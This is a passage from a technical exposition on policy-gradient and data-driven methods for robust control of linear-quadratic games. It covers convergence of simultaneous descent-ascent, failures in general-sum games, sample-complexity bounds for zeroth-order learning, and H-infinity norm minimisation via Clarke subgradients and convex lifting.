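One shortcut keeps the double loop but gives the adversary only N_L steps for each controller step. Zhang and colleagues report that even N_L = 1 works well if the initial K is robustly stabilising. In the other shortcut, simultaneous descent-ascent, both players compute a natural gradient step from the same pair (K, L) and then update together. This also worked from robust starts, even with the same step size for both players. Results from non-robust starts were mixed.

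Surprisingly, more inner training is not always safer. A single inner step usually worked and a complete inner loop provably works, but some runs with a finite N_L above 1 failed from a robust start.

The table shows two runs of the simultaneous version on the scalar system, both with a step size of 0.05 and starting at L = 0.

| Steps taken | K and L from K = −6.6 | K and L from K = −4.6 |
|---|---|---|
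| 0 | −6.60, 0 | −4.60, 0 |
| 1 | −5.36, −0.19 | −5.18, 0.35 |
| 2 | −5.19, −0.03 | −5.30, 0.49 |
| 5 | −5.30, 0.44 | −5.42, 0.71 |
| 10 | −5.44, 0.76 | −5.48, 0.83 |

Both runs approach the equilibrium at (−5.50, 0.88), although K = −4.6 is not robustly stabilising and ordinary alternating training fails from both starts. Zhang and colleagues moved K from −4.6 into the robust interval before running single steps, but in this system the scalar formulas give convergence without that adjustment, because the controller enters the robust interval before the adversary can destabilise it. With a step size of 0.005, the controller enters the interval after nine steps, while the adversary needs about 50 to destabilise a controller frozen at −4.6.

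In the run from −6.6, K first overshoots the equilibrium and comes close to the LQR gain of −5.20, because the adversary has barely begun to learn. The second step raises the worst-case cost from 34.3s to 35.6s. The double-loop proof requires that this cost never rise, so it does not apply to this run, even though the run succeeds.

The same proof suggests how an incomplete inner loop could fail. Let E be the controller's natural-gradient bracket at the adversary's best response, and let F be the bracket at the gain where the adversary stopped. The leading change in the required reserve is then −2η(F'E + E'F) instead of −4ηE'E. With several state variables, the first matrix can be positive in some direction even when F is close to E, and the old P then no longer certifies the new K. This is consistent with the failures Zhang and colleagues saw, but it doesn't establish their cause.

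An incomplete inner loop should also continue from the adversary's previous gain. The full double loop can restart from L = 0 in each round because it trains the adversary to convergence. If the adversary instead takes only ten steps of size 0.005 from L = 0 in each round, the scalar controller settles at about −5.26, a fifth of the way from the LQR gain to K*. Nothing diverges, so the training curve would not show that the controller has hardly adapted to the adversary.

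### Why small steps converge near the equilibrium

Let k = K − K* and l = L − L* be small errors. At the equilibrium both brackets are zero, so a small change in either gain leaves P unchanged to first order. A simultaneous natural gradient step therefore changes the errors to

k − 2η[(Ru + B'P*B)k + B'P*C l] and

l − 2η[(Rw − C'P*C)l − C'P*B k].

Now add up the squares of all the entries of k and l. To first order in η, the step reduces this squared distance by 4η times

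tr(k'(Ru + B'P*B)k) + tr(l'(Rw − C'P*C)l) + tr(k'B'P*C l) − tr(l'C'P*B k).

The last two terms are equal, so they cancel. The first two are positive for any nonzero error, because both curvature matrices are positive definite. The step's other effects are of order η², so for small enough η every step brings the pair closer.

The usual statement of this argument uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update direction. In a zero-sum game, its cross terms have opposite signs and cancel in its symmetric part, leaving only the players' own curvatures. The argument also works for plain gradient steps, with a suitably weighted distance if the players use different step sizes.

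In the scalar system, the Jacobian is

2 × [[−7.88, −2.29], [2.29, −1.31]],

with eigenvalues of about −13.9 and −4.5. Simultaneous steps therefore converge locally for any η below about 0.144. At η = 0.05, the slower part of the error shrinks to 0.78 of its size at each step, which matches the later rows of the table. In the game kl from earlier, the diagonal entries are zero, so nothing damps the rotation caused by the cross terms.

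The cross terms can even help convergence. As Rw falls towards the threshold of 0.8325, the adversary's curvature tends to zero, yet the eigenvalues tend to −15.4 and −1.6. The cross terms rotate the adversary's error into the controller's error, which the controller's curvature then damps. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) analyses this effect in quadratic games where one player's damping is negligible. In such games the plain distance to the equilibrium may barely shrink, so the proof adds a small correction that mixes the two players' errors.

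### How far the local result reaches

The local result gives no radius within which training succeeds, and it does not show that a pair starting further away stays stable as it approaches the equilibrium.

For example, suppose the scalar system starts at K = −5.2 and L = 4. Here K is the robustly stabilising LQR gain, and the pair (K, L) is stabilising, with a growth factor of 0.96. But the adversary's penalty exceeds the cost of state and control, so the controller lowers J by letting the state grow. One simultaneous step of size 0.005 raises the growth factor to 1.08, past the stability boundary of 1, and smaller steps cross it too. A robust initial K therefore does not guarantee stability, which also depends on the adversary's initial gain.

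Starting at L = 0 avoids this problem because the stage cost is then positive. When a pair with positive stage cost has a growth factor close to 1, P becomes very large and dominates both updates. The controller's step lowers the growth factor by about 2ηB²P, while the adversary's raises it by about 2ηC²P. Since B² is nine times C², equal step sizes lower the growth factor overall.

This protection depends on the players' relative speeds. Starting from K = −4.6 with very small steps, the scalar run still converges if the adversary takes 16 steps for each controller step, although the growth factor rises from 0.63 to about 0.74 before falling. If the adversary takes 100 steps instead, the system becomes unstable. Making the adversary much faster is a standard way to stabilise adversarial training, but here it leads to the same failure as the full inner loop.

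The standard analysis of speeds assumes the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which means that gradient dominance holds for each player against every fixed opponent. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) proves exponential convergence of simultaneous steps if the condition holds at every point. Vyas and Bullins (2026), in *Online Min-Max Optimization*, give the zero-sum LQ game as an example of the condition and bound the performance of alternating steps when the cost changes over time.

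However, the LQ game cannot satisfy the condition for all stabilising gains. The adversary has no best response at K = −4.6, and the controller has none at L = −2.56, so there is no optimal payoff to compare with the current one. The condition can hold on a smaller region, but a convergence proof would then need a stability result, again missing, showing that training never leaves that region.

Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, extend the PL condition to any number of players and show that LQ costs satisfy it when the gains are bounded. Their theorems also assume that every player always has a best response and that gradients change at a bounded rate everywhere, but in the LQ game the gradient can become infinite at the edge of stability. Their LQ players have positive costs, with no subtracted disturbance penalty.

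Other recent proofs avoid the difficulty. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves convergence for single alternating policy gradient steps, but on a constrained domain, where no policy can make the cost infinite. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026), which covers zero-sum LQ games in continuous time with random noise, still trains one player in an inner loop.

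*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) lists several single-loop methods from control theory. These are forms of policy iteration, which evaluates the current pair of gains and then replaces them outright, so their convergence proofs do not apply to small gradient steps.

### When the game is not zero-sum

Mazumdar and colleagues proved that even the local result can fail for plain policy gradient in general-sum LQ games, where each player minimises its own quadratic cost.

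With the sign convention used here, an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of the players' gradients at an equilibrium means attraction if its real part is positive and repulsion if it is negative. Suppose the Jacobian has eigenvalues of both kinds and none with a real part of zero. The starting points that lead to the equilibrium then lie on a surface of lower dimension. For small step sizes the update is smooth and invertible, so tracing this surface backwards through the updates still gives a set of volume zero. A random start near the equilibrium therefore almost surely fails to converge to it, however small the steps.

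To find such games, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled systems with two state variables and two players, each with a single input. They fixed the first player's input matrix and costs and varied the second player's influence on the first state variable (b), its cost on the second state variable (q) and its cost of control (r). For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1, computed the equilibrium by another method and checked the eigenvalues.

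Depending on the setting, policy gradient would avoid the equilibrium in 0% to 25% of the games. The highest rate came at r ≈ 0.35, with b = 0 and q = 0.01. The paper reports a rate of at least 5% for every q and r tested with b = 0, but also no failures for b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. These results are hard to reconcile because both seem to include b = 0. The experiment still shows that games where policy gradient avoids the equilibrium are easy to find, though the percentages apply only to this way of sampling games.

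Training was also run in two of the games. Both players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and took steps of size 0.05, but in both games they moved away and settled into a cycle. Averaging the gains over time did not recover the equilibrium either.

The local argument can fail in general-sum games because of the cross terms. In a zero-sum game, both players share one matrix P, which neither gain changes to first order at the equilibrium. In a general-sum game, each player has its own cost matrix, and the first player's still changes with the second player's gain. The cross terms then need not cancel, and what remains can outweigh the players' own curvatures. For example, the Jacobian [[1, 2], [2, 1]] has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Each player is at a minimum of its own cost, but if one gain rises slightly and the other falls, each player can lower its cost by moving its gain further in the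 same direction.

A disturbance game stops being zero-sum if a designer gives the controller a bonus for smooth motion, rewards the adversary only when the robot falls, or includes the disturbance penalty only in the adversary's objective. Dropping that penalty from the controller's cost changes the controller's problem even though the controller does not choose w, because w = −Lx and the controller influences x.

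In the scalar system, this change moves the equilibrium from (−5.50, 0.88) to about (−5.52, 0.85). The cross terms of the update's Jacobian, before doubling, change from −2.29 and 2.29 to −3.05 and 2.26. They no longer cancel, but both eigenvalues remain negative. Eigenvalues vary continuously with the costs, so a small enough departure from a zero-sum game always preserves local convergence, but convergence isn't guaranteed under strong reward shaping.

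Convergence also depends on the update rule. In *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024) reran one of Mazumdar and colleagues' two cycling games, starting within 0.1 of the equilibrium. Natural gradient steps of size 0.1 converged, and so did Gauss-Newton steps of size 0.5. The plain gradient has two repelling directions in that game, and rescaling the gradient can remove both. If there were only one, rescaling could not remove it, because multiplying the Jacobian by a positive definite matrix preserves the sign of its determinant. Guan and colleagues warn that the natural gradient still fails with a poorly chosen step size, and that its convergence in general is not fully understood.

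The proposed method converged in far fewer iterations than Gauss-Newton. All players jointly solve the one-step game implied by their current cost matrices, whereas in Gauss-Newton each player responds to the others' old gains. Solving the game jointly requires a central solver or a model that every player knows.

*Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds that with three or more players, whether an equilibrium attracts nearby gains can also depend on whether the players update in turn or all at once.

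Another remedy is to add a penalty to each player's cost for deviating from a chosen stabilising policy, as Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) do in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*. A large enough penalty gives every eigenvalue a positive real part, even if the chosen policy is far from the equilibrium. Their LQ example cycles without the penalty, but a weight of 0.001 was enough to prevent this. The penalty also pulls the result towards the chosen policy, so they recommend the smallest weight that stabilises training.

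### Robust equilibria with several players

In a game with several real players, a controller may need protection against the others' mistakes without treating them as enemies. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, design each player's policy against a fictitious adversary that chooses the other players' inputs. If their policies prescribe inputs v and the adversary chooses d instead, its penalty is

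s‖d‖² + m‖d − v‖².

A large m keeps the adversary close to what the other players actually do. With s = 0, letting m tend to infinity gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If m tends to zero and s is large enough for a finite worst case, each player solves a separate H-infinity problem. Values of m in between give equilibria called strategically robust equilibria.

The first example has one state variable, with x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t). At the Nash equilibrium, the state shrinks by only about 2% per step for most of the horizon (a growth factor of about 0.98), so a small error by either player can have a large effect. If the first player uses m = 1.2, the growth factor falls to about 0.46.

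When players commit to whole input sequences in advance, Velasevic and colleagues do obtain global convergence of simultaneous gradient steps. Each player and its adversary play a zero-sum game, so their mutual cross terms cancel as before. Only the deviation penalties couple different players. For two players with quadratic costs, the condition is

(m₁m₂)² < 16 a₁b₁a₂b₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are lower bounds on the curvature of the players' costs in their own inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the corresponding positive bounds for their adversaries. The condition fails near the Nash equilibrium, where m₁ and m₂ are large. The proof also relies on a cost that is convex in each player's inputs and concave in its adversary's, which feedback gains do not provide.

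For feedback gains over an infinite horizon, the convergence proof instead covers repeated best responses. It requires that each player can solve its own H-infinity problem. If every m is also small enough, one player's gain barely affects another's best response, and the iteration converges geometrically to an equilibrium that is unique within a chosen ball of gains. Full best responses are therefore safe here, unlike in the controller-adversary game, but the equilibrium differs from the original one.

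In a three-step task with two players, the second player's actions had a random constant bias. Making the first player robust lowered its median cost from 5.18 to 4.40 and its 95th percentile from 43.7 to 33.0, but raised its 5th percentile from 0.07 to 0.65. In a network of five nodes, two outer nodes attacked the central one. Robust design cut the central node's cost from 19.7 to 9.2 under attack but raised it from 2.5 to 4.5 without an attack. The random-bias test is better evidence because the attackers in the network used the exact policy the robust controller was designed to resist.

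Robustness sometimes lowered the players' combined cost even when nobody deviated. In the three-step task, each player did more to guard against the other doing too little, and the state ended closer to the target.

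## Learning the equilibrium from sampled trajectories

The convergence proofs for double-loop updates use exact gradients, which depend on A, B and C. A learner that does not know these matrices cannot solve the Riccati equation, evaluate the gradient formulas or test whether K is robustly stabilising. It can still run the system with a chosen pair of gains and record the states and total cost. RARL normally works this way, because the designer treats the simulator as a black box. The learner usually also has to apply disturbances of its own choice, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real machine.

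### Estimating a gradient from costs

Zeroth-order methods estimate a gradient from costs alone. The learner draws a random direction U, a matrix of unit length with the same shape as K, and runs the system with the gain K + rU, where r is a small radius. It then computes

(d/r) J(K + rU) U,

where d is the number of entries in K, and averages the result over many directions.

For small r, J(K + rU) is approximately J(K) + r⟨∇J, U⟩, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The J(K) term averages to zero because U and −U are equally likely. In the other term, r cancels, and the average of ⟨∇J, U⟩U is ∇J/d because a random unit direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along each axis. Multiplying by d gives the gradient.

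In the scalar system, take K = −6 and L = 0, the adversary's best response. The exact gradient is −12s. Let s = 1, with every trial starting at 1 or −1, and perturb K by r = 0.1. A trial at K = −5.9 has cost 35.88 and gives a gradient estimate of 358.8. A trial at K = −6.1 has cost 38.29 and gives −382.9. The average of the two estimates, −12.02, is very close to the exact value of −12, but each estimate is off by about 370. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes roughly 138,000 trials.

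A smaller radius requires more trials, a hundred times as many at r = 0.01. A radius of 1 requires far fewer, but the average becomes −15.05, and half the trials use K = −7, which is not robustly stabilising.

A two-point estimate avoids most of the noise. The learner runs K + rU and K − rU from the same initial state with the same random noise, and uses half the difference between the two costs. J(K) cancels within each pair, so two trials already give −12.02. This works in a simulator but not on a real machine, where the learner can't replay the same noise.

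The natural gradient also needs the state correlation matrix Σ, which the learner estimates by averaging xx' over recorded states. Fazel and colleagues took these states from the perturbed runs. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2021) instead uses a second run with the unperturbed gains, which removes a bias but doubles the number of runs.

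The 2021 paper also gives two reasons to train an adversary, even though risk-sensitive control has the same solution without one. First, the risk-sensitive cost is the logarithm of an average, so estimates of it are biased, and the bias is hard to control with a fixed number of samples. Second, the matrix Σ for that problem describes the system's states under the worst disturbance, which can be observed by running the system against a trained adversary but not from ordinary noisy runs.

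### No warning at the edge

In LQR, a learner that keeps its cost below a fixed level stays at least a fixed distance from the edge of the stabilising set, and it can choose its sample size based on that distance. In the game, keeping the worst-case cost below a fixed level does not guarantee such a distance.

Consider a game of finite length in which the controller uses K = −6 at the first step. This cancels the state, so the next state is −0.15w. Let P₁x² be the worst-case cost from the second step onwards. The adversary compares its penalty, 2.0736w², with the later cost, 0.0225P₁w². While P₁ is below 92.16 its best disturbance is zero, and the worst-case cost from x(0) is exactly 37x(0)². Above 92.16 the worst-case cost is infinite. If errors in the later gains push P₁ from 40 to 92, this cost does not change at all, and a slightly larger error makes it infinite. (Random noise during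 the run would make the average cost rise with P₁, but only to a finite level.)

Zhang and colleagues proved in their paper on H-infinity constraints that, with a known model, natural gradient steps keep the gain K inside the robust set on their own. But their certificate for the new gain may have arbitrarily little slack. A sampling error larger than the slack can move K out of the robust set, and errors add up over many steps. A fixed number of trials only limits the error to a fixed size, so a proof needs one safety margin that holds for the whole run.

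### A margin for the whole run

*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* obtains such a margin for games with a fixed number of steps. Each player has a separate gain for every step. Any pair of these gain sequences has finite cost, so the only possible failure is that the adversary has no best response. A best response exists if Rw − C'PC is positive definite at every step, where P is the worst-case cost matrix.

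Let ζ be the smallest eigenvalue of Rw − C'PC, over all steps, under the initial controller. The proof allows P to grow by at most ζ/(2‖C‖²) in any direction. This growth lowers the eigenvalues of Rw − C'PC by at most ζ/2, so they remain at least ζ/2 for every gain that satisfies the bound.

Exact natural gradient steps never increase P, but a sampled step may increase it by an amount that shrinks as the estimate improves. With enough trials per step, the total increase over the run stays within the allowance with high probability. The initial controller determines the allowance, so the designer can choose a single radius, batch size and step size before training begins.

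The same construction would fail in the infinite-horizon scalar game. At K = −6.6, P is 54.12 and ζ is about 0.86, so the allowance would permit any P up to 73.1. But the worst-case cost in the robust interval never exceeds 64.7, so this limit excludes nothing. At the edge of the interval, K loses robustness because two solutions of the Riccati equation merge, while Rw − C'PC is still above 0.6. The 2021 paper leaves the infinite-horizon case open for this reason, noting that the robust set is more complicated in that case.

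The algorithm is a double loop. For each controller step, the learner draws a batch of perturbed gains, trains an adversary against each one by sampling, and measures the resulting costs. The paper proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about ε⁻⁵ samples are enough to bring the average squared size of the natural gradient bracket E below ε. The algorithm takes about 1/ε controller steps, and each step needs about ε⁻⁴ perturbed gains because both the perturbation radius and the permitted error shrink in proportion to ε.

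That figure leaves out the trajectories used to train the adversaries. For comparison, the paper cites a bound of ε⁻² for LQR, where the estimate does not have to be accurate enough to keep P from growing in any direction.

The simulations use a system with three state variables and a horizon of five steps. In one experiment, the adversary learned from a million samples per step while the controller used exact gradients. In another, the controller used half a million perturbed gains per step while the adversary's response was computed from the model. Both experiments converged, but none used sampling for both the controller and the adversary. In a separate test with exact gradients, the controller's natural gradient step had to be about a twelfth as large when the initial margin ζ was 0.02 as when it was 0.50.

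The paper also tests three shortcuts with exact gradients: alternating single steps, giving the adversary a step size a thousand times the controller's, and taking ten adversary steps per controller step. All three diverged, even with step sizes between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸. These runs did not require the initial controller to be robust, so they are weak evidence that the shortcuts would fail when started from a robust one.

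### Fewer trajectories

*Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of trajectories by several orders of magnitude. Wu's master's thesis of the same title (2023) gives the details, along with the total for the 2021 method, including the adversaries' training.

The main change is to train one adversary per controller step and keep it fixed while perturbing K. This works because the adversary's reaction to a small change in K has no first-order effect on the cost. A tighter analysis of the estimation error also permits a larger radius and less accurate adversaries.

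The table gives the orders of growth for single-point estimates, without constants or logarithmic factors in the totals.

| | 2021 method | Wu, average over the run | Wu, last controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller steps | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻¹ | log(1/ε) |
| Perturbed gains per step | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | ε⁻² |
| Adversaries trained per step | one per perturbed gain | one | one |
| Trajectories per adversary | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻² | ε⁻² |
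| Total trajectories | ε⁻⁹ | ε⁻³ | ε⁻² |

Making ε ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by a billion for the 2021 method, by a thousand for Wu and colleagues' first result, and by a hundred for their second. Two-point estimates also reduce the bound in their first result to ε⁻².

The first two columns bound the average squared size of E, which doesn't guarantee that the final controller performs well. Wu therefore has the algorithm return a controller chosen at random from the run. The last column bounds the final controller's worst-case cost at no more than ε above the equilibrium cost.

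The proof of this stronger result combines two inequalities that hold within the safety margin. An exact step lowers the worst-case cost by at least a constant times ‖E‖². The remaining gap to the equilibrium cost is at most another constant times ‖E‖², which is a form of gradient dominance. Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap. With exact gradients, this gives linear convergence from every robust starting point, whereas the 2021 paper proved a linear rate only near the equilibrium.

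The two inequalities also make the totals comparable, because the gap and ‖E‖² bound each other up to constants. A controller within ε by one measure is therefore within a constant times ε by the other.

Wu tested both methods on the 2021 paper's example. When the adversary's responses were computed from the model, the two methods needed a similar number of controller steps, so the new method's advantage is that each step takes less work. When both loops used samples, the new method made progress over about a billion trajectories, while the old one could not complete a single controller step. That step would take at least 500 billion trajectories, because it uses half a million perturbed gains and training an adversary for each one takes at least a million.

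A billion trajectories is still a lot for a problem with three state variables and five steps. The bounds show only how many trajectories are sufficient, and neither work gives a lower bound on how many any method needs.

### Learning from the states

A zeroth-order estimate uses only the total cost of each perturbed run, but the recorded states contain much more information. In the scalar system without noise, three suitable transitions determine A, B and C exactly, because each gives a linear equation in these three unknowns.

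The transitions must be varied enough to separate the effects of the two inputs. If both players follow fixed gains, u and w are linear functions of x, and the learner can identify only the closed-loop matrix A − BK − CL from the data. The learner must therefore vary both inputs independently of the state, which control theorists call excitation.

Four other approaches learn from the transitions, and they differ in what they need before learning can begin. Asma Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf introduced Q-learning for LQ games in 2007. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, analyse policy iteration with an error at every step. Wang and colleagues estimate the model during play, and *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* learns the gains without estimating a cost matrix.

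| Method | Starting point | Excitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | Robustly stabilising K | Random initial state and noise at every step, covering all directions |
| Q-learning | None for the calculation itself | x, u and w vary independently |
| Policy iteration with errors | Robustly stabilising K | Control input varies independently of x |
| Online model estimation | A model with a solvable game, and its gains | Information about x, u and w grows in proportion to time |
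| Critic-free policy iteration | A stabilising pair (K, L) | One batch of data that passes a rank test |

**Q-learning.** The Q-function gives the cost of applying u and w now and playing the equilibrium of the remaining game afterwards. If that later cost is x'Px, the Q-function is

x'Qx + u'Ru u − w'Rw w + (Ax + Bu + Cw)'P(Ax + Bu + Cw).

This is jointly quadratic in x, u and w, so the learner can fit its coefficients, six for the scalar system, by least squares. Minimising over u and maximising over w then gives new gains and a new P without estimating A, B or C separately.

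The calculation can start from P = 0 and needs no stabilising controller. In the scalar system, P then goes through 1, 7.1, 23.0, 32.0, 33.7 and 33.95 as it converges to 33.97. The first gains would let the state more than double at each step, so on a real machine the engineer would want to collect the data with another controller that keeps the state bounded. Wu notes that the 2007 paper gives no bound on the number of samples.

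**Policy iteration with errors.** Cui and colleagues use Gauss-Newton steps with η = ½ for the controller and an inner loop for the adversary. They treat the algorithm as a dynamical system disturbed by estimation errors. If every error is small enough, K converges to a neighbourhood of K* whose size depends on the errors. They also prove that the inner loop does not need more and more iterations as training proceeds.

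The scalar system shows why this method can tolerate errors over an infinite horizon. An exact step from anywhere in the robust interval lands between −5.87 and −5.50, so an error of up to about 0.54 in each update cannot take K out of the interval. Earlier errors also shrink quickly. Near the equilibrium, an exact step reduces an error of 0.1 to about 0.003, so if every update is off by at most 0.1, K settles within about 0.103 of K*. But an error of 0.6 at the equilibrium could move K to −4.90, where the adversary has no best response.

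The data-driven version works even when the disturbance is Gaussian noise that the learner cannot measure. Cui and colleagues also propose a way to learn the initial robust controller, which the policy gradient methods assume is already available. Another way to find one is to minimise the H-infinity norm using sampled trajectories.

**Online model estimation.** Wang and colleagues fit A, B and C by regularised least squares and then solve the game for the estimated model. The estimated game may have no equilibrium even if the real one does. In the scalar system, where C is −0.15, this happens if the estimate of C exceeds about 0.237 in absolute value and the other parameters are correct.

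The algorithm therefore keeps the last model whose game it could solve. When a new estimate arrives, it moves in a straight line from the old model towards the estimate, as far as it can while meeting two conditions. The model must stay within a confidence region around the estimate, and the game must remain solvable with a fixed margin. The paper does not prove that some point on the line always meets both conditions.

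Wang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost per step at equilibrium. They prove that regret grows no faster than √T. Most of it comes from the random noise that both players add to their inputs for excitation. Using a slightly wrong model adds only about log²T, because the error in the gains shrinks like 1/√t and the extra cost is proportional to the square of that error.

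The bound on the second term assumes that information about every combination of x, u and w grows in proportion to time, which the added noise does not seem to ensure. Once the gains settle, the inputs are fixed multiples of the state plus the added noise. The noise has variance 1/√T, so it contributes only about √T of information over the whole run. With this slower growth, the same calculation gives a model-error term of about √T log²T, so the overall rate would change only by logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption or justifying it more rigorously.

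Their simulation is also an easy case because the system is stable without any control and the initial model is a perturbed copy of the true one.

**Critic-free policy iteration.** Most policy iteration methods estimate the cost matrix P (the critic) along with the gains. With 100 state variables and one input per player, P has 5,050 unknown entries, while the two gains have only 200 in total.

*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* removes P before the regression. Over any time interval, P enters the equation only through the change in x'Px between its endpoints. The algorithm combines the equations from many intervals so that these changes cancel, leaving only the gains as unknowns.

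One batch of data is enough for all the updates. A rank test shows whether the batch determines the gains uniquely, and its result is the same at every stabilising pair, so the engineer can run it once before training. The data can pass this test without determining P. The initial pair only has to stabilise the system together, so K need not be robust on its own. The resulting gains match those of simultaneous policy iteration, an older method, and its convergence guarantee applies under the same assumptions.

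## Finding a robust controller by minimising the H-infinity norm

Both the double loop that keeps every controller robust and the policy gradient methods that learn from data must start from a robustly stabilising K. An engineer may have only a K that stabilises the system without being robust. Ordinary LQR training sometimes produces a robust gain. In the scalar system, it does so at Rw = 2.0736 but not at Rw = 1. In their RARL paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a more dependable first stage, which is to lower the weighted H-infinity norm below 1 before starting the game.

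The H-infinity norm can guide training even where the worst-case cost is infinite and has no gradient to follow, as at K = −4.6, where the norm is 1.33. The norm compares disturbances of equal energy, which amounts to limiting the adversary's total energy instead of penalising its use. With that limit, the worst damage is finite for every stabilising K.

### Repairing a bad start

Here h(K) denotes the weighted norm and h* its smallest value. The repair repeats the step K ← K − αg, where g approximates the gradient of h at K. To find each entry of g, the learner raises and lowers the matching entry of K by a small amount ε and divides the difference between the two values of h by 2ε.

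This requires a way to evaluate h for any stabilising gain. If the model is known, a standard bisection algorithm computes h. Otherwise the engineer must estimate h from experiments, for example by power iteration. In a system with one input and one output, power iteration repeatedly feeds the system a rescaled, time-reversed copy of its last response until the input resembles the worst disturbance.

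Zhang and colleagues ran the repair on the scalar system from K = −4.6, with α = 0.007 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The slope there is about 1.34, so the first step moves K by only 0.009. K enters the robust interval after 55 steps, according to the scalar formula. Single alternating steps then converged quickly, but they also converge without the repair, so this run doesn't show that the repair was needed.

Their larger example is a better test because game training had failed on it, though it is still only one system. They estimated the slope from random two-point perturbations, a method that also works with noisy norm measurements. After the repair, all three update rules they tried converged to K*.

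The repair has two weak points. The tiny ε in the scalar run works only because a computer can evaluate the norm almost exactly. If each measured norm were off by one millionth, the estimated slope could be off by 100. The fixed α is also risky near the edge of stability. At K = −3.8, which is still stabilising, the slope is about 1,800, so a step with α = 0.007 would move K to about −16.6, far outside the stabilising interval. Zhang and colleagues left a theoretical guarantee for the repair to future work.

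### Kinks in the norm

In the scalar system, descent on h cannot get stuck, because h decreases towards K = −6 from both sides. This is much less obvious with several state variables, since h is neither convex nor smooth.

Guo and Hu (2022), in *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, identify two reasons the H∞ norm is a nonsmooth function of K. First, the norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies, and the frequency where it occurs can change abruptly as K changes. Second, the amplification at a fixed frequency is the largest singular value of a matrix, and a different singular value can become the largest as K changes. Similarly, the maximum of 1 + k and 1 − k has a kink at k = 0, where the larger function changes, although both functions are smooth.

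For the scalar system, h has a kink of the first kind at its minimum, K = −6, where the worst disturbance switches between constant and alternating. The slope of h is 0.18 just above the kink and −0.39 just below it, so it does not shrink to zero as an ordinary gradient method approaches the best gain.

The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing gradient with a set. At K, this set consists of the limits of the gradients at points where h is smooth, as those points approach K, and every weighted average of those limits. Its elements are called Clarke subgradients. At K = −6, they fill the interval from −0.39 to 0.18. This interval contains zero, so K = −6 is a Clarke stationary point.

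A Clarke stationary point is not always a minimum. The function −|x| has slopes of 1 and −1 on either side of zero, so zero is Clarke stationary even though it is the maximum. The norm is a maximum of smooth functions, so its kinks point downwards and it cannot have a peak of this shape. Therefore, h has no downhill direction at any Clarke stationary point.

Finding a good step is still difficult, because the gradient at a single point does not show whether there is a kink nearby. The Goldstein subdifferential accounts for nearby kinks because it contains all weighted averages of the Clarke subgradients at points within a distance δ of K. Let F be its element of smallest norm. If F is not zero, a step of length δ in the direction −F lowers h by at least δ‖F‖.

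With δ = 0.2, two such steps take the scalar controller from −4.6 to −4.8 and then to −5.0, where h is 0.97. Each step's length is fixed in advance, so a steep slope near the edge of stability can't make the step so long that K leaves the stabilising set.

### Convex lifting

Guo and Hu prove that every Clarke stationary point of h is a global minimum when the controller sees the full state. Their proof uses a convex lifting, a change of variables that makes a nonconvex problem convex by adding variables.

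In the simplest case, a change of variable alone makes a nonconvex function convex. The function (ln x)² is not convex for positive x, but substituting y = ln x gives y², which is convex. The original function's only stationary point, x = 1, is therefore its global minimum. Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control* that many control problems have no such direct substitution, but become convex once the matrix from a stability certificate is added as a variable.

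For the norm, this matrix is the P of the bounded real lemma. K has a norm of at most γ when some positive definite P satisfies

x'(Q + K'Ru K)x − γ²w'Rw w + y'Py ≤ x'Px, where y = (A − BK)x + Cw,

for every x and w. The products of K and P make this inequality nonconvex. Now set P = γY⁻¹, K = ZY⁻¹ and x = Yξ, and divide by γ:

(ξ'YQYξ + ξ'Z'Ru Zξ)/γ + y'Y⁻¹y ≤ ξ'Yξ + γw'Rw w, where y = (AY − BZ)ξ + Cw.

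The right-hand side is linear in Y, Z and γ. Each term on the left is a square divided by a positive quantity, like v²/s, which is convex in v and s together. The triples (Y, Z, γ) that satisfy the inequality for every ξ and w therefore form a convex set.

Suppose K is not optimal. One point of this set represents K with level h(K), and another represents the best gain with level h*. The straight line between them stays in the set, and the level falls linearly along it from h(K) to h*. Each point on the line gives a gain ZY⁻¹ whose norm is no larger than the level at that point. These gains trace a curve starting at K, and h decreases in the curve's initial direction at a rate of at least h(K) − h*. A Clarke stationary point has no such direction, so it must be a global minimum.

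*Extended Convex Lifting for Policy Optimization of Optimal and Robust Control* (Zheng, Pai and Tang, 2025) turns this construction into a general framework that also covers nonsmooth costs.

### From convergence to rates

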